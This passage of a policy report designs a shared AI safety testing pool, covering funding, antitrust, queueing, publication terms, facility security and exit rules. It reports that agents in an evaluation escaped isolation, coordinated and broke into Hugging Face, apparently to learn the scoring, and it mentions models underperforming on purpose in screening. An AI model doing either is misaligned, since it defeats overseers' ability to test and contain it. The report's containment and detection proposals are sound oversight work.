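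Some of this work helps other developers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the fund supported a set of tests on bacterial threats and the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model could help with dangerous laboratory work. Two of its grantees, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, contributed to the biological tests of Reflection AI's Beam. A small grant programme can therefore support the specialists and tasks that a pool would need, even if it can't afford to test many models.

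The fund has been less successful at staying independent. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, as the fund's independent administrator. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, which is the companies' own association, took over managing the grants. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined research projects.

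Koivula and Tlaie used Meridian's role as their example of independent management only weeks after Meridian announced it was closing. Any new fund should name a replacement manager in its founding rules, so that its members don't take control by default if the first one closes.

### Antitrust law

Competitors that pool money or compute also have a legal reason to limit their involvement in the fund. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains how courts might apply it to AI developers. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal, whatever the companies' motives. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

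Laboratories can collaborate on safety, for example by testing jointly or sharing compute, and Felstead thinks courts would probably allow most such collaborations. Lawyers may still advise against them, because a company can spend heavily on its defence even if it wins. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those that were already public.

The risk grows if a pool does more than test. If its members promise not to release any model that fails, for example, a court could see this as an agreement between competitors to limit output. Felstead considers an arrangement in which a shared auditor tests every company's models and, if one company fails, the others must also pause some of their work. A court might apply the rule of reason if the auditor is independent and its tests are objective, but the companies could not count on this. Members could also get into trouble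 by sharing release dates or pricing plans while arranging tests.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some antitrust protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research ventures, which can include testing. A venture that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But the Act does not cover agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products. A pool that reports results and leaves release decisions to each developer would fit the Act much better than one that can block releases.

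The companies could also ask the Justice Department to review their plans in advance. The department may decline to state its view, and a favourable answer does not stop it from suing later. Broader guidance is scarce because the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

Private customers can sue regardless of the government's view. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

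Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. According to the suit, the leaders of the other three companies confirmed their agreement the same day. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and suggested a narrow government waiver for safety discussions. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

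The plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow for safety, but they don't want competitors to arrange the slowdown among themselves. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The suit is about slowing development, so it is weak evidence that a testing pool would be illegal. But it will probably make company lawyers more cautious about any joint project.

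An independent administrator can reduce the danger by dealing with each developer separately. It would calculate contributions from a published formula, choose the testers, and keep each developer's release dates and results from the others. Competitors would then have little reason to meet. This would not protect developers that used the administrator to pass messages or agree on a delay. The AI Safety Fund offers less separation now that the Forum runs it directly.

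A compulsory levy would carry even less antitrust risk. Felstead writes that developers would not break antitrust law by pausing work if a law required them to. The same reasoning should apply to a payment required by law, since the companies would not have agreed on it among themselves.

### Charging by ability to pay

Taxpayers may reasonably object to paying for tests of models from some of the world's richest companies, which could spend the savings on capability research. But excluding these companies from the pool would leave the most capable models without an independent test. It would be better to include them and charge them the full cost.

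Smaller developers could pay less according to their means. For example, the pool could charge each developer the full cost of the tests or 0.05 percent of the cost of training its model, whichever is lower. The next table uses the thirty-person firm's bill as the full cost.

| Cost of training | 0.05 percent | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million (Arcee's Trinity Large) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $191 million (the older estimate for Gemini) | $95,500 | $95,500 |
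| $1 billion | $500,000 | $341,640 |

If 30 smaller developers each paid $10,000, the fees would raise $300,000 of the $3.9 million needed. The levy could easily cover the other $3.6 million.

Fees based on training costs alone would be too easy to manipulate. A large company could put a model in a small subsidiary, or adapt another developer's model for less than $1,000 and owe the pool 50 cents. Fees should also depend on the parent company's wealth and the money a startup has raised. Reflection AI, for example, could afford the full price even with no sales.

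Large developers would rightly complain that they were paying for their competitors' tests. They would also benefit from those tests, since a disaster caused by a small developer's model could bring strict new rules for the whole industry. The pool could count a company's levy towards the cost of its own tests, so that the company did not pay twice. The pool should not give the biggest contributors more votes or an earlier place in the queue, because they could then buy the influence that the pool was supposed to remove.

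Some public money would still be worthwhile. A government could pay to set up the pool before the first contributions arrive, and promise to cover the smaller developers' tests if the levy falls short.

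## Setting the rules for joining

Even a well-funded pool will sometimes have more models to test than its testers can handle, so it needs rules on who may apply and who goes first. It also has to decide whether participation is optional. Developers that join will want to know beforehand what they must hand over and what the testers may publish.

### Who may apply and who goes first

A pool can admit companies or individual models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for regulating companies. Developers now alter their models almost weekly. Many thresholds based on a model's characteristics would also have missed the first "reasoning" models (those that work through a problem at length before answering), even though they were plainly at the frontier. A pool could approve each company in advance and then give every new model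 its own place in the queue.

Ball would cover only frontier companies, partly because they are few enough to watch. That limit makes sense for a regulator, but it would exclude a thirty-person firm. A pool meant for developers that can't test alone should accept anyone who plans to release a general-purpose model, including one adapted from somebody else's.

In this invented example, four developers apply on the same day to a pool whose one testing team needs four weeks per model. The pool first runs its cheap automated tests and gives each model a screening score out of 100 for dangerous knowledge. It doubles the score of an open-weight model because nobody can recall it after release.

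| Applicant | Staff | Share of testing it can't do itself | Screening score | Open weights | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 4,000 | 10% | 70 | No | 70 |
| Thirty-person firm | 30 | 80% | 30 | Yes | 60 |
| Biology startup | 12 | 40% | 60 | Yes | 120 |
| Shopping startup | 5 | 95% | 10 | No | 10 |

The biology startup has retrained an open model on virology papers, and it employs virologists who can do much of the testing. The shopping startup has adapted a model to answer customers' questions and can do almost none of the testing.

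| Rule | Starts now | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | Shopping startup | Biology startup | Thirty-person firm | Laboratory |
| Greatest need first | Shopping startup | Thirty-person firm | Biology startup | Laboratory |
| Greatest danger first | Biology startup | Laboratory | Thirty-person firm | Shopping startup |

Ranking by size or need puts the shopping assistant first, although it is the least likely of the four to hurt anyone. The biology startup has the most worrying model, but it would wait four or eight weeks and might lose patience and publish before then. Danger is therefore the best basis for the order. Need is more useful for deciding what the pool should supply and how much to charge.

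A model with a low score might never reach the front of the queue if higher-scoring ones kept arriving. The pool could add five points for each week of waiting, which would raise the shopping startup's score to 70 after 12 weeks. A laboratory could also crowd out smaller developers by submitting one model after another. If the pool reserved a second team for companies that can't hire their own testers, the thirty-person firm would wait four weeks instead of eight.

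Cheating is harder to prevent. If a high score leads to a longer test, a developer may submit a version of its model that does badly on purpose. The pool could check low-scoring models at random and briefly retrain a copy of each on similar tasks, which can bring out abilities the model didn't show at first.

### How a voluntary pool misses careless developers

A fair queue does nothing about developers that never join it. Suppose 30 developers each release one model a year. Ten are careful, ten are average and ten are careless. The chance that a model has a serious danger its developer hasn't noticed is 1 percent in the careful group, 3 percent in the average group and 10 percent in the careless group. Without a pool, the expected number of dangerous releases each year is:

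> (10 × 0.01) + (10 × 0.03) + (10 × 0.10) = 1.4

A full test finds 80 percent of these dangers, and the developer then fixes them. Even a free test costs the developer $10,000 in staff time and delay, so a developer joins only if it thinks a test is worth more than that. Careful developers value a test at $200,000, average ones at $40,000 and careless ones at $5,000.

| Terms | Who joins | Dangerous releases per year | Reduction |
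|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | Nobody | 1.40 | None |
| Voluntary, $50,000 fee | Careful | 1.32 | 6% |
| Voluntary, free | Careful and average | 1.08 | 23% |
| Everyone takes part | All 30 | 0.28 | 80% |

The free pool attracts two-thirds of the developers but removes less than a quarter of the danger. The fee makes this worse by driving away the average developers. The safest members stay, whereas a price rise in insurance tends to drive them out.

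The pool that charges a fee would find a danger only about once in 12 years, because its members would already have checked their models carefully. Legislators might take this record as evidence that AI models are safe, or that the pool wastes money.

These results depend on the assumption that careless developers value tests least. But some of them might join because a good result would reassure customers. The pool would then test more of the dangerous models, but it would also have members with a strong motive to exaggerate their test results.

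### Ball's offer of legal protection

A government could encourage joining by offering something in return. Ball proposes protection from some tort lawsuits, in which people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully injured them or damaged their property.

Under the plan, a legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies that write safety standards for AI developers. Each body would need technical and legal expertise and would have to show that it was independent of the industry. A developer could ask any one of these bodies for a certificate, and that body would audit the developer once a year. While certified, the developer could not be sued in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the body withdrew the certificate.

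Developers might choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. A careful company would have a reason to avoid a body known for accepting careless companies. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and would keep it for serious misconduct. If one body certified most of the industry, though, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence at all.

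Ball defends the exchange by arguing that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and people cheated by phone can't sue the telephone company. Ball adds that judges and juries without technical knowledge would otherwise set the first AI safety standards, and that only about half the money paid out in tort cases reaches the victims. But people harmed by the misuse of a certified developer's model could usually sue only the person who misused it, who may have no money. The plan benefits the public only if the audits prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

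The offer is worth most to rich developers. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing harm for which its developer would owe $500 million. A company that could pay in full would value the protection at about $5 million, far more than the $341,640 cost of the thirty-person firm's tests. A startup with only $5 million left can't lose more than that, so the protection is worth at most $50,000 to it.

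Among equally wealthy companies, legal protection is worth more to those with riskier models, which is the opposite of a fee's effect. But a careless developer may not realise that its model is risky, so a pool that wants small developers to join would need to offer free tests as well as legal protection.

Ball thinks open-weight models could have their own standards. Ball expects courts to hold publishers of these models responsible however careful they were, because a developer can always guard a closed model more tightly. The offer should therefore be especially attractive to these publishers.

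### Requiring developers to take part

A law could instead require every developer to have its models tested. In aviation, for example, a manufacturer can't put a new airliner into passenger service until a regulator has certified the design. But aviation regulators have agreed standards for a safe aircraft, and no such standard exists for open-weight models. For now, a law could require developers to have their models tested and report the results, without setting a pass mark.

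Some developers would ignore the law. If three of the ten careless developers in the example ignored it, there would be 0.52 dangerous releases a year. That is still 63 percent fewer than with no pool, and less than half as many as with the free voluntary pool.

The United States currently relies on promises from leading companies, and Executive Order 14409 rules out a compulsory licence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while accepting that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank must admit its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

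Public pressure can also persuade a famous company to join. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors the same week California sued it over safety failures, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the move to political pressure. A small developer gets much less attention, so its decision to join is more likely to depend on price, reward or law.

A reasonable law would require the cheap automated tests for every general-purpose model before release, and the full set for models that score high on them. The pool would have to provide the cheap tests free and within a fixed time. Otherwise, the law would penalize small developers for the pool's delays.

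### What the developer and the testers hide from each other

The developer and the testers each have secrets that the other wants. The developer wants to protect its model, and the testers want to protect their questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. They define it with sets, which in words amounts to two conditions:

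> (what the developer hides) ∩ (what the tester needs) ≠ ∅
>
> (what the tester hides) ∩ (what the developer needs) ≠ ∅

The symbol ∩ means everything that belongs to both sets, and ≠ ∅ means there is at least one such thing. If both conditions hold, each side has to trust the other. If only one holds, there is an ordinary privacy problem, which one side might solve by promising secrecy.

A developer may want to hide a model's weights, internal design, training methods, training data and the details of its safeguards. Competitors could copy the methods, and the data could expose the developer to copyright claims. A tester may need some of the same things. Training data, for example, can show whether a model solved a problem by reasoning or had already seen the answer. A tester who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token needs fewer repeat runs, which would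 lower the pool's computing bill.

The pool should require a copy of the model without safeguards, which CAISI often receives, and should identify the exact version. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another. If the model is open-weight, the pool can compute a digital fingerprint of the file it tested, and anyone who downloads the released model can check that it matches. Customers of a closed model never see the file, so they would need an inspector to make the comparison.

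Testers may want to hide their scoring methods as well as their questions, so that developers don't build models just to score well. But a developer whose model gets an alarming result will want to see the questions, either to fix the problem or to check for a mistake.

When testers reach a model through the developer's service, the developer can record every question they send. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is partly why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, and not on the fully secret one. They argue that current methods of outside testing rarely protect the tester, and they explore solutions based on cryptography and special hardware.

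The thirty-person firm can avoid most of the difficulty by giving the pool a copy of its model. The pool then runs the tests on its own machines, so the questions never leave them. Leading laboratories are unlikely to allow this, so the pool could reserve its most sensitive questions for a separate computer that neither side controls alone and that releases only the scores. If the developer disputed a score, an independent specialist could examine the questions and answers.

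A pool also has to stop its testers from carrying secrets between competitors. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its models' design from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. METR's team at Anthropic works apart from its colleagues, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. A pool with only two virologists could not easily keep a separate team for each developer. It could make testers wait before moving to a direct competitor, but would then need more specialists to do the same number of tests.

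### What the testers may publish

The Department of Energy's laboratories let users pay to keep their results secret, but a testing pool can't offer developers that option. It therefore has to agree on publication rules with each developer before anyone sees a result. Two recent sets of agreements show how much these rules can vary.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what was removed. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models'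 design.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements set a separate scope for each assessor.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
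| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Scope | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff can see | Agreed topics, such as one large training run for METR |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not on an approved list |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert attempts to control them. If Apollo learns something only from conversations with OpenAI staff, it can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week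 review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI had already listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles for assessors. A short delay is sensible when a report would reveal a weakness that someone could exploit. Without a deadline, though, a developer could withhold an embarrassing report until after a launch.

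Critics noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that none of them involves checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams.

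OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

Anthropic's terms for METR are better on paper, but they don't apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a thirty-person firm, is at that level while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic can therefore still block SecureBio from publishing on the danger that most concerns the firm.

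It is also too early to know how narrow the redactions will be. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's heavy redactions to METR's separate November assessment made it harder to check, but defended them as a way to avoid helping other developers go faster. The same defence would apply to many later findings about how a leading laboratory works.

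A pool could apply one set of terms to every developer, so that none could reward an accommodating tester with better access. Developers would have no veto and could request redactions only for trade secrets, personal data and information useful to attackers. Someone outside both organisations would settle disputes. The pool could allow 30 days to fix a problem before publication, and longer only if publishing would endanger people. Every report should state which redactions affected its conclusions, as METR's and Apollo's agreements already allow.

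### Keeping several developers' models in one place

A shared facility would hold unreleased models from several companies, along with the questions and answers used to test them. It would have to keep out thieves and prevent the models being tested from escaping.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

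Mother Jones reports that the three investigators had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' analysis was often wrong or lacked key details. The account of why the other agents broke in is therefore less certain than the fact that they did.

If the account is right, a testing pool would be an obvious target for the models it tests, because it holds the scoring rules and answer keys. The pool should keep these on machines that a model under test can't reach, and add the scores after the run finishes. It should also separate each developer's model from the others, and separate agents within a test unless the testers want to study their cooperation.

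Software settings alone are not enough protection, since someone can get them wrong, as happened in the test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The most dangerous tests need machines with no physical connection to the internet. For tasks that require websites or other outside services, the pool would have to build imitations. Staff should watch these tests as they run and have the authority to stop them at once, and a separate team should check the isolation before each test.

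Ordinary public research compute is a poor place to test AI models for hacking ability, because universities design their supercomputers so that many people can connect from elsewhere and share storage. A programme like NAIRR could still host question-and-answer tests, but hacking tests would need a separate, closed section.

Human attackers already target testing organisations. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a digital key to its account for running public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. A pool that held several companies' unreleased models would be a more valuable target.

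The pool can reduce the expected loss from theft by deleting each model after its test. Suppose the facility has a 1 percent chance of a serious theft each year, and a thief would take every model stored there. If ten developers each left a model there all year, the expected loss would be 0.1 models a year. If each model stayed for only one month, the facility would hold an average of 0.83 models at a time, and the expected loss would fall to about 0.008 models a year. The pool would need to keep each model's fingerprint and test records, but not its weights.

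Leading laboratories can reduce the risk further by having the pool's testers work on their premises, as METR does at Anthropic. The facility would then mostly store small developers' models, many of which their owners plan to publish anyway. But the testers would have to bring their questions into a building the laboratory controls.

### What a developer may say after a test

A developer that has waited for a test and agreed to publish the result will want to advertise it. The pool should let the developer name the version tested, the dates, the dangers covered and the main results, with a link to the full report. It should not let the developer call the model "certified safe", because a test can miss rare failures.

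For example, suppose a model gives useful help with a weapon once in every 2,000 attempts. A tester who makes 500 attempts has a 78 percent chance of seeing no failure at all:

> (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

If the public then made a million such attempts, about 500 would succeed. More testing would help, but other causes of error would remain, such as a danger that nobody thought to test for or a user who improves the model after release.

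Even an accurate summary can mislead if it leaves out a reservation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An advertisement that quoted only the agreement would be true, but most readers would think the review was more favourable than it was.

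Testers have had to correct such impressions before. METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which examined OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's warning that it could not reliably judge the launched model without testing the final version and doing its own retraining. METR also describes its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal trials of testing procedures and says it had no formal arrangement with either company at the time.

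Permission to cite a result should therefore end when the developer changes the model in a way that could affect that result. A company that adapts the thirty-person firm's model should not be able to advertise the firm's result as its own.

Ball's certificates would need particularly careful wording because they would have legal force. They would confirm that a developer had met a standard of care, but a careful developer can still release a dangerous model. Customers who took the certificate as proof of safety might drop their own precautions while having less chance of compensation if something went wrong.

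## Setting the rules for leaving

A developer that has agreed to publish its results may change its mind when the early ones look bad. If it can then leave the pool and keep those results secret, the rules for joining don't protect anyone. So a pool also needs rules for leaving, and developers should see them before they join.

### Five kinds of exit

| What happens | Effect on the public | Effect on the developer | Effect on the remaining members |
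|---|---|---|---|
| The developer declines a test before it starts | Learns nothing about the model | Saves time but may miss a danger | Shorter queue |
| The developer withdraws once results look bad | May never hear of a danger that testers had begun to see | Avoids a bad report | They have helped pay for a test with no report, and customers trust the pool less |
| The developer moves to a private tester | Gains if the new tester is better, loses if it is only more lenient | Pays more, perhaps for a faster test | Fewer members share the fixed costs |
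| The pool expels the developer | Loses sight of a company that has already broken the rules | Loses cheap tests, and perhaps its duties too | Better protection if the company was leaking test questions |
| A government or funder ends access | Loses a test for reasons that may have nothing to do with the model | May have no tester just before a release | May lose their own tests as well |

Declining a test harms the pool least, because the testers have found nothing yet. If declining at short notice leaves specialists idle, the pool can charge for their time, as NASA once did at its wind tunnels.

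Moving to another tester can be reasonable if the pool is slow or lacks the right expert. But a developer that can move in secret can keep trying until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose each tester has an 80 percent chance of finding a real danger, and a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. A developer that tried three testers and published only the best result would get a clean report for a dangerous model 49 percent of the time:

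> 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

If a developer had to publish all three results, the chance that every tester missed the danger would be less than 1 percent. In practice, testers who use similar tasks will tend to miss the same things, so extra tests would help less than this. The pool should still let developers move to another tester, as long as the pool's findings go to the new tester and stay on record.

A government can end access even when the developer and the testers both want to continue. CAISI, for example, had no permanent legal standing when it signed its May 2026 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give it that standing, but none had passed.

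### When it pays to withdraw

In this invented example, the thirty-person firm is partway through a full test. The early results look bad, and the firm now thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the final report will call its model dangerous. A good report would bring in contracts worth $500,000. A bad one would cost $1 million in repairs, delay and lost customers. The expected value of staying is:

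> (0.4 × $500,000) − (0.6 × $1,000,000) = −$400,000

If the firm can leave secretly and for free, it will. The risk of a later lawsuit does little to deter it. If a dangerous model had a 1 percent chance of ruining the firm, which has $5 million, that would add only $30,000 to the expected cost of leaving.

The firm would have been happy to start the test, because at that point it thought the chance of a bad report was 10 percent, which made the test worth $350,000. If members can leave secretly, the firm does better by leaving whenever the chance of a bad report rises above one in three. If other members reason the same way, the pool will publish mostly good reports, whatever its testers find.

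Now suppose the pool announces every withdrawal from a test under way, keeps its findings, and reports any serious danger. When a withdrawal is announced, customers guess the reason, and the firm loses $150,000 in contracts. By this stage, the testers have seen enough to report the danger in 75 percent of the cases where the final report would have been bad. Leaving then costs the firm an expected 0.6 × 0.75 × $1 million, or $450,000, on top of the $150,000 in lost contracts.

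| Rule | Expected value of leaving | Expected value of staying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and free | $0 | −$400,000 | Leave |
| Announced, findings discarded | −$150,000 | −$400,000 | Leave |
| Not announced, findings kept and reported | −$450,000 | −$400,000 | Stay |
| Announced, findings kept and reported | −$600,000 | −$400,000 | Stay |

Keeping the findings changes the decision. The announcement alone would do so only if it cost the firm more than $400,000.

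Keeping the findings works less well early in a test. If the testers had seen enough in only a quarter of the bad cases, leaving would cost the developer $300,000 even with both rules in force, and it would still leave. The pool can fix this by finishing the test after the developer leaves. The final report then appears anyway, so the developer gains nothing by leaving.

The pool can also make a bad result less costly. Suppose the firm has 30 days to fix the problem, and the published report covers both the danger and the repair. If this cut the cost of a bad result to $300,000, staying would be worth $20,000, and the firm would stay even if it could leave in secret. But this works only for dangers that the developer can repair, and training an open-weight model to refuse requests is not a lasting repair.

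### Notice and unfinished tests

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has a standard contract for joint research with companies. Members of its AI consortium also sign a cooperative research agreement, according to NIST (2026). CAISI's agreements with the five leading developers may have different terms, but the standard contract is a useful starting point for a pool.

Under NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), either side can end the work on 30 days' written notice. That would be just long enough to complete a four-week test. But the contract requires only "reasonable efforts" on the research, so a developer that had given notice would have no firm duty to finish the test.

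The disputes clause allows an even faster exit. During a dispute, both sides must keep working as the head of the relevant NIST unit directs. But if the signatories can't settle it, either side can end the contract immediately. A developer with bad early results could dispute them, refuse every settlement and leave without waiting 30 days.

A pool should have separate rules for leaving the pool and for stopping a test. A developer could leave on 30 days' notice, but any test under way would continue to the end. If the pool had its own copy of the model, it could finish the test without the developer's help. A leading laboratory could still cut off the testers, because its model runs on its own machines. The pool would then have to publish its findings so far and report that the laboratory had ended the test.

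The developer needs some protection too. If the pool leaks the developer's model or stops doing the work, the developer should be able to ask an independent person to suspend the test within days, but a bad score should not count as a reason.

### Findings and public notice

Under the NIST contract, each side may use the data from the work for its own purposes, even after the contract ends. Each side must give the other 30 days to review a planned publication. The review is meant to catch trade secrets and ideas that someone might still patent, so a company could not use it to block a result just because it was embarrassing.

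A testing pool would need to change three of the contract's other terms:

- The two sides must exchange all data first produced in the work. If testers wrote new questions for a developer's model, they would have to hand them over, and the developer could train its next model on them.
- Data that a company produces alone, in its own facilities and at its own expense, can count as its confidential information. A laboratory that ran the tests itself might claim the results as a trade secret, so the pool's staff should run the tests and record the scores.
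- NIST must return or destroy the company's material when the contract ends, unless the two sides agree otherwise in writing. A pool should delete the weights only after it has finished the test.

NIST's contract promises confidentiality, but it also leaves government employees free to report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general. A pool should go further and require its testers to report serious dangers to a regulator, whether or not the developer is still a member.

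The public notice can be much shorter than the report. It should include the model's name, the date of withdrawal, how far the test had got, and the developer's explanation. It should also state whether the developer had seen any results. Without that detail, a company that leaves because of a long queue would look as suspicious as one that leaves because of a bad score.

### Repaying the pool

American pension law has well-developed rules for charging a company that leaves a pool. In a multiemployer pension plan, several companies pay into one fund for their workers' pensions. If one company leaves, the plan still owes that company's workers the pensions they have earned, and the remaining companies may have to make up any shortfall.

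Under OpenJurist's *29 USC 1381*, an employer that withdraws completely or partly is therefore liable for its share of "unfunded vested benefits", the pensions that workers have earned but the plan lacks the money to pay. Casemine's *29 U.S.C. § 1382* requires the plan to calculate what the employer owes, notify it and collect the money.

The share depends on the employer's past contributions, according to the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Primer Withdrawal Liability United States*. The employer can pay in instalments, normally for no more than 20 years. Any amount still unpaid then passes to the remaining employers, as the American Action Forum's *Issues in Multiemployer Pensions Withdrawal Liability* explains.

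A testing pool could apply the same method to its staff contracts and rent. Suppose the pool that tests 30 smaller developers for $3.9 million a year has committed to another $3 million of these costs. The thirty-person firm pays a $10,000 fee, and three large companies split the $3.6 million levy equally.

| Departing member | Share of yearly contributions | Exit charge |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty-person firm | 0.26% | About $7,700 |
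| Large company | 30.8% | About $923,000 |

The charge would weaken a large contributor's threat to leave and would hardly burden a small firm. But it would do almost nothing to stop the small firm from hiding a bad result, because withdrawing in secret saves the firm $400,000. The firm paid $10,000 for tests that cost $341,640, so even if it had to repay the whole $331,640 subsidy, it would still be better off leaving.

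Larger charges might deter small firms or prove impossible to collect. The Society of Actuaries' *U.S. Multiemployer Pension Plan Withdrawal Liability Basics and Collectibility* (2018) reports that charges for leaving multiemployer pension plans have become very large and that plans face barriers to collecting them. A pool should therefore use repayment to cover costs it has already committed to, and rely on the rules about findings to prevent concealment. An older NIST agreement follows a similar principle. The company gets back its unspent contributions, but NIST can keep some of the money for up to a year after the agreement ends to pay costs it has already committed to.

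Under pension law, an employer can also withdraw partially by ending its contributions for one workplace while continuing to operate there, according to *Withdrawal liability*, a guide from PBGC, the federal agency that insures pensions. An AI developer could similarly send the pool its harmless models and withhold its most capable one. The pool should treat this as a partial withdrawal and announce it.

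PBGC looks at an employer's whole corporate group when it decides whether a complete withdrawal has taken place, according to its *Withdrawal Liability Proposed Rule*. A pool could use the same rule to stop a developer from moving a risky model into a subsidiary that never joined.

If all or nearly all the employers leave a pension plan, those that withdraw in the same plan year lose the 20-year limit and other relief. Members of a failing testing pool would also have a reason to leave before the others, because the last ones would be left with the bills. A similar rule would reduce that incentive, but it might also keep companies paying for a pool that should close.

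### Expulsion and return

A pool needs the power to expel a developer that steals test questions or repeatedly refuses to pay. It should normally give the developer a chance to fix the problem first. NIST's *Research License* (2012), a contract for using the agency's patents, requires NIST to give written notice and 30 days to remedy a breach before ending the licence.

NIST can end its research contract immediately if a foreign company or government gains control of its partner. A testing pool that used classified questions would need a similar rule. But a change of owner doesn't make a model safer, so the pool should continue its unclassified tests.

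Expulsion should end a developer's access to cheap tests and any vote it has, but its duties should continue. Otherwise a careless developer could escape an unwelcome test by getting expelled for not paying. As long as a former member offers a tested model, it should report serious incidents and tell the pool about changes that could affect the test result. It should also stop using the pool's name in ways that suggest continuing approval. NIST's contract bans implied endorsements, and the ban still applies after the contract ends.

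The pool sometimes changes its rules. When NIST revised its AI consortium in May 2026, existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. A developer that refuses new terms should be free to leave, and the old terms should still cover any model it has already submitted.

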